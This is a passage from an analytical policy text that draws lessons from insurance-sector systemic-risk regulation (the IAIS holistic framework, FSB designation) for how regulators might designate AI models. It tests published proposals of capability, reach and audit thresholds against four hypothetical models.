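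The main reason was that the list covered only part of the problem. If many insurers hold similar bonds and sell them at the same time, prices fall and other owners are hurt, even if no insurer is in danger of failing. The IAIS's *Holistic Framework for Systemic Risk in the Insurance Sector* (2018) therefore proposed monitoring the whole sector along with individual firms. It also criticised the "binary approach", in which only a small group of designated insurers faced extra requirements. Under the new system, supervisors apply stricter measures to many more insurers, in proportion to their activities.

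IAIS (2022) described the replacement as more comprehensive, more forward-looking and more useful in a crisis. The association designed the new system, so its assessment is not independent, though the FSB agreed and reaffirmed its decision in November 2025.

Supervisors still collect data from individual insurers and calculate scores for monitoring, and the FSB kept the right to declare publicly that a particular insurer is systemically important (FSB, 2025). The IAIS's *Holistic Framework for Systemic Risk in the Insurance Sector* (2019), which describes the revised score, treats size and global activity as possible amplifiers of risk that "are not sources of risk on their own". It also adds an absolute assessment to the relative rankings, so an insurer's result no longer depends only on how it compares with others.

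The insurers' experience applies to only some AI harms. If many lenders use similar models and reject the same applicants, no score for a single model will show the problem, and the regulator has to look at the whole market. Spreading duties in proportion to risk would also make the exact cut-off less important. But one model can be enough for a serious cyberattack, and a regulator that stopped designating individual models would be poorly placed to prevent that. The case for designation is stronger for such harms than it was for insurers.

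### Published proposals and the same four models

Some researchers have proposed combining several indicators for AI models, and the four invented models can be used to test their ideas.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability score measures general ability, which the example does not include. If B was good at cyberattacks but average at everything else, it would probably score below the reference model. C would also score below it if C was as ordinary as its test score suggests, because the capability score does not count users.

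Röttger and colleagues measure reach in people, not firms. On the further assumption that each business user stands for 100 people, A reaches 20 million, C 9.5 million, D 300,000 and B 200,000. The cut-off Röttger and colleagues suggest, in the low millions, would catch A and C. A separate reach trigger would therefore catch C, which a capability test alone would miss. If the Commission instead averaged reach with the other measures, B's small audience would lower its score, as it did under the Basel formula.

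Vanschoren's two tiers of tests could miss B because it might never reach the full safety tests. Brundage and colleagues' audit proposal avoids this problem because crossing the threshold for one specific risk is enough. With a threshold of 50 on the dangerous-capability test, the proposal would catch B whatever its size, but it would need a separate measure of dependence to catch C.
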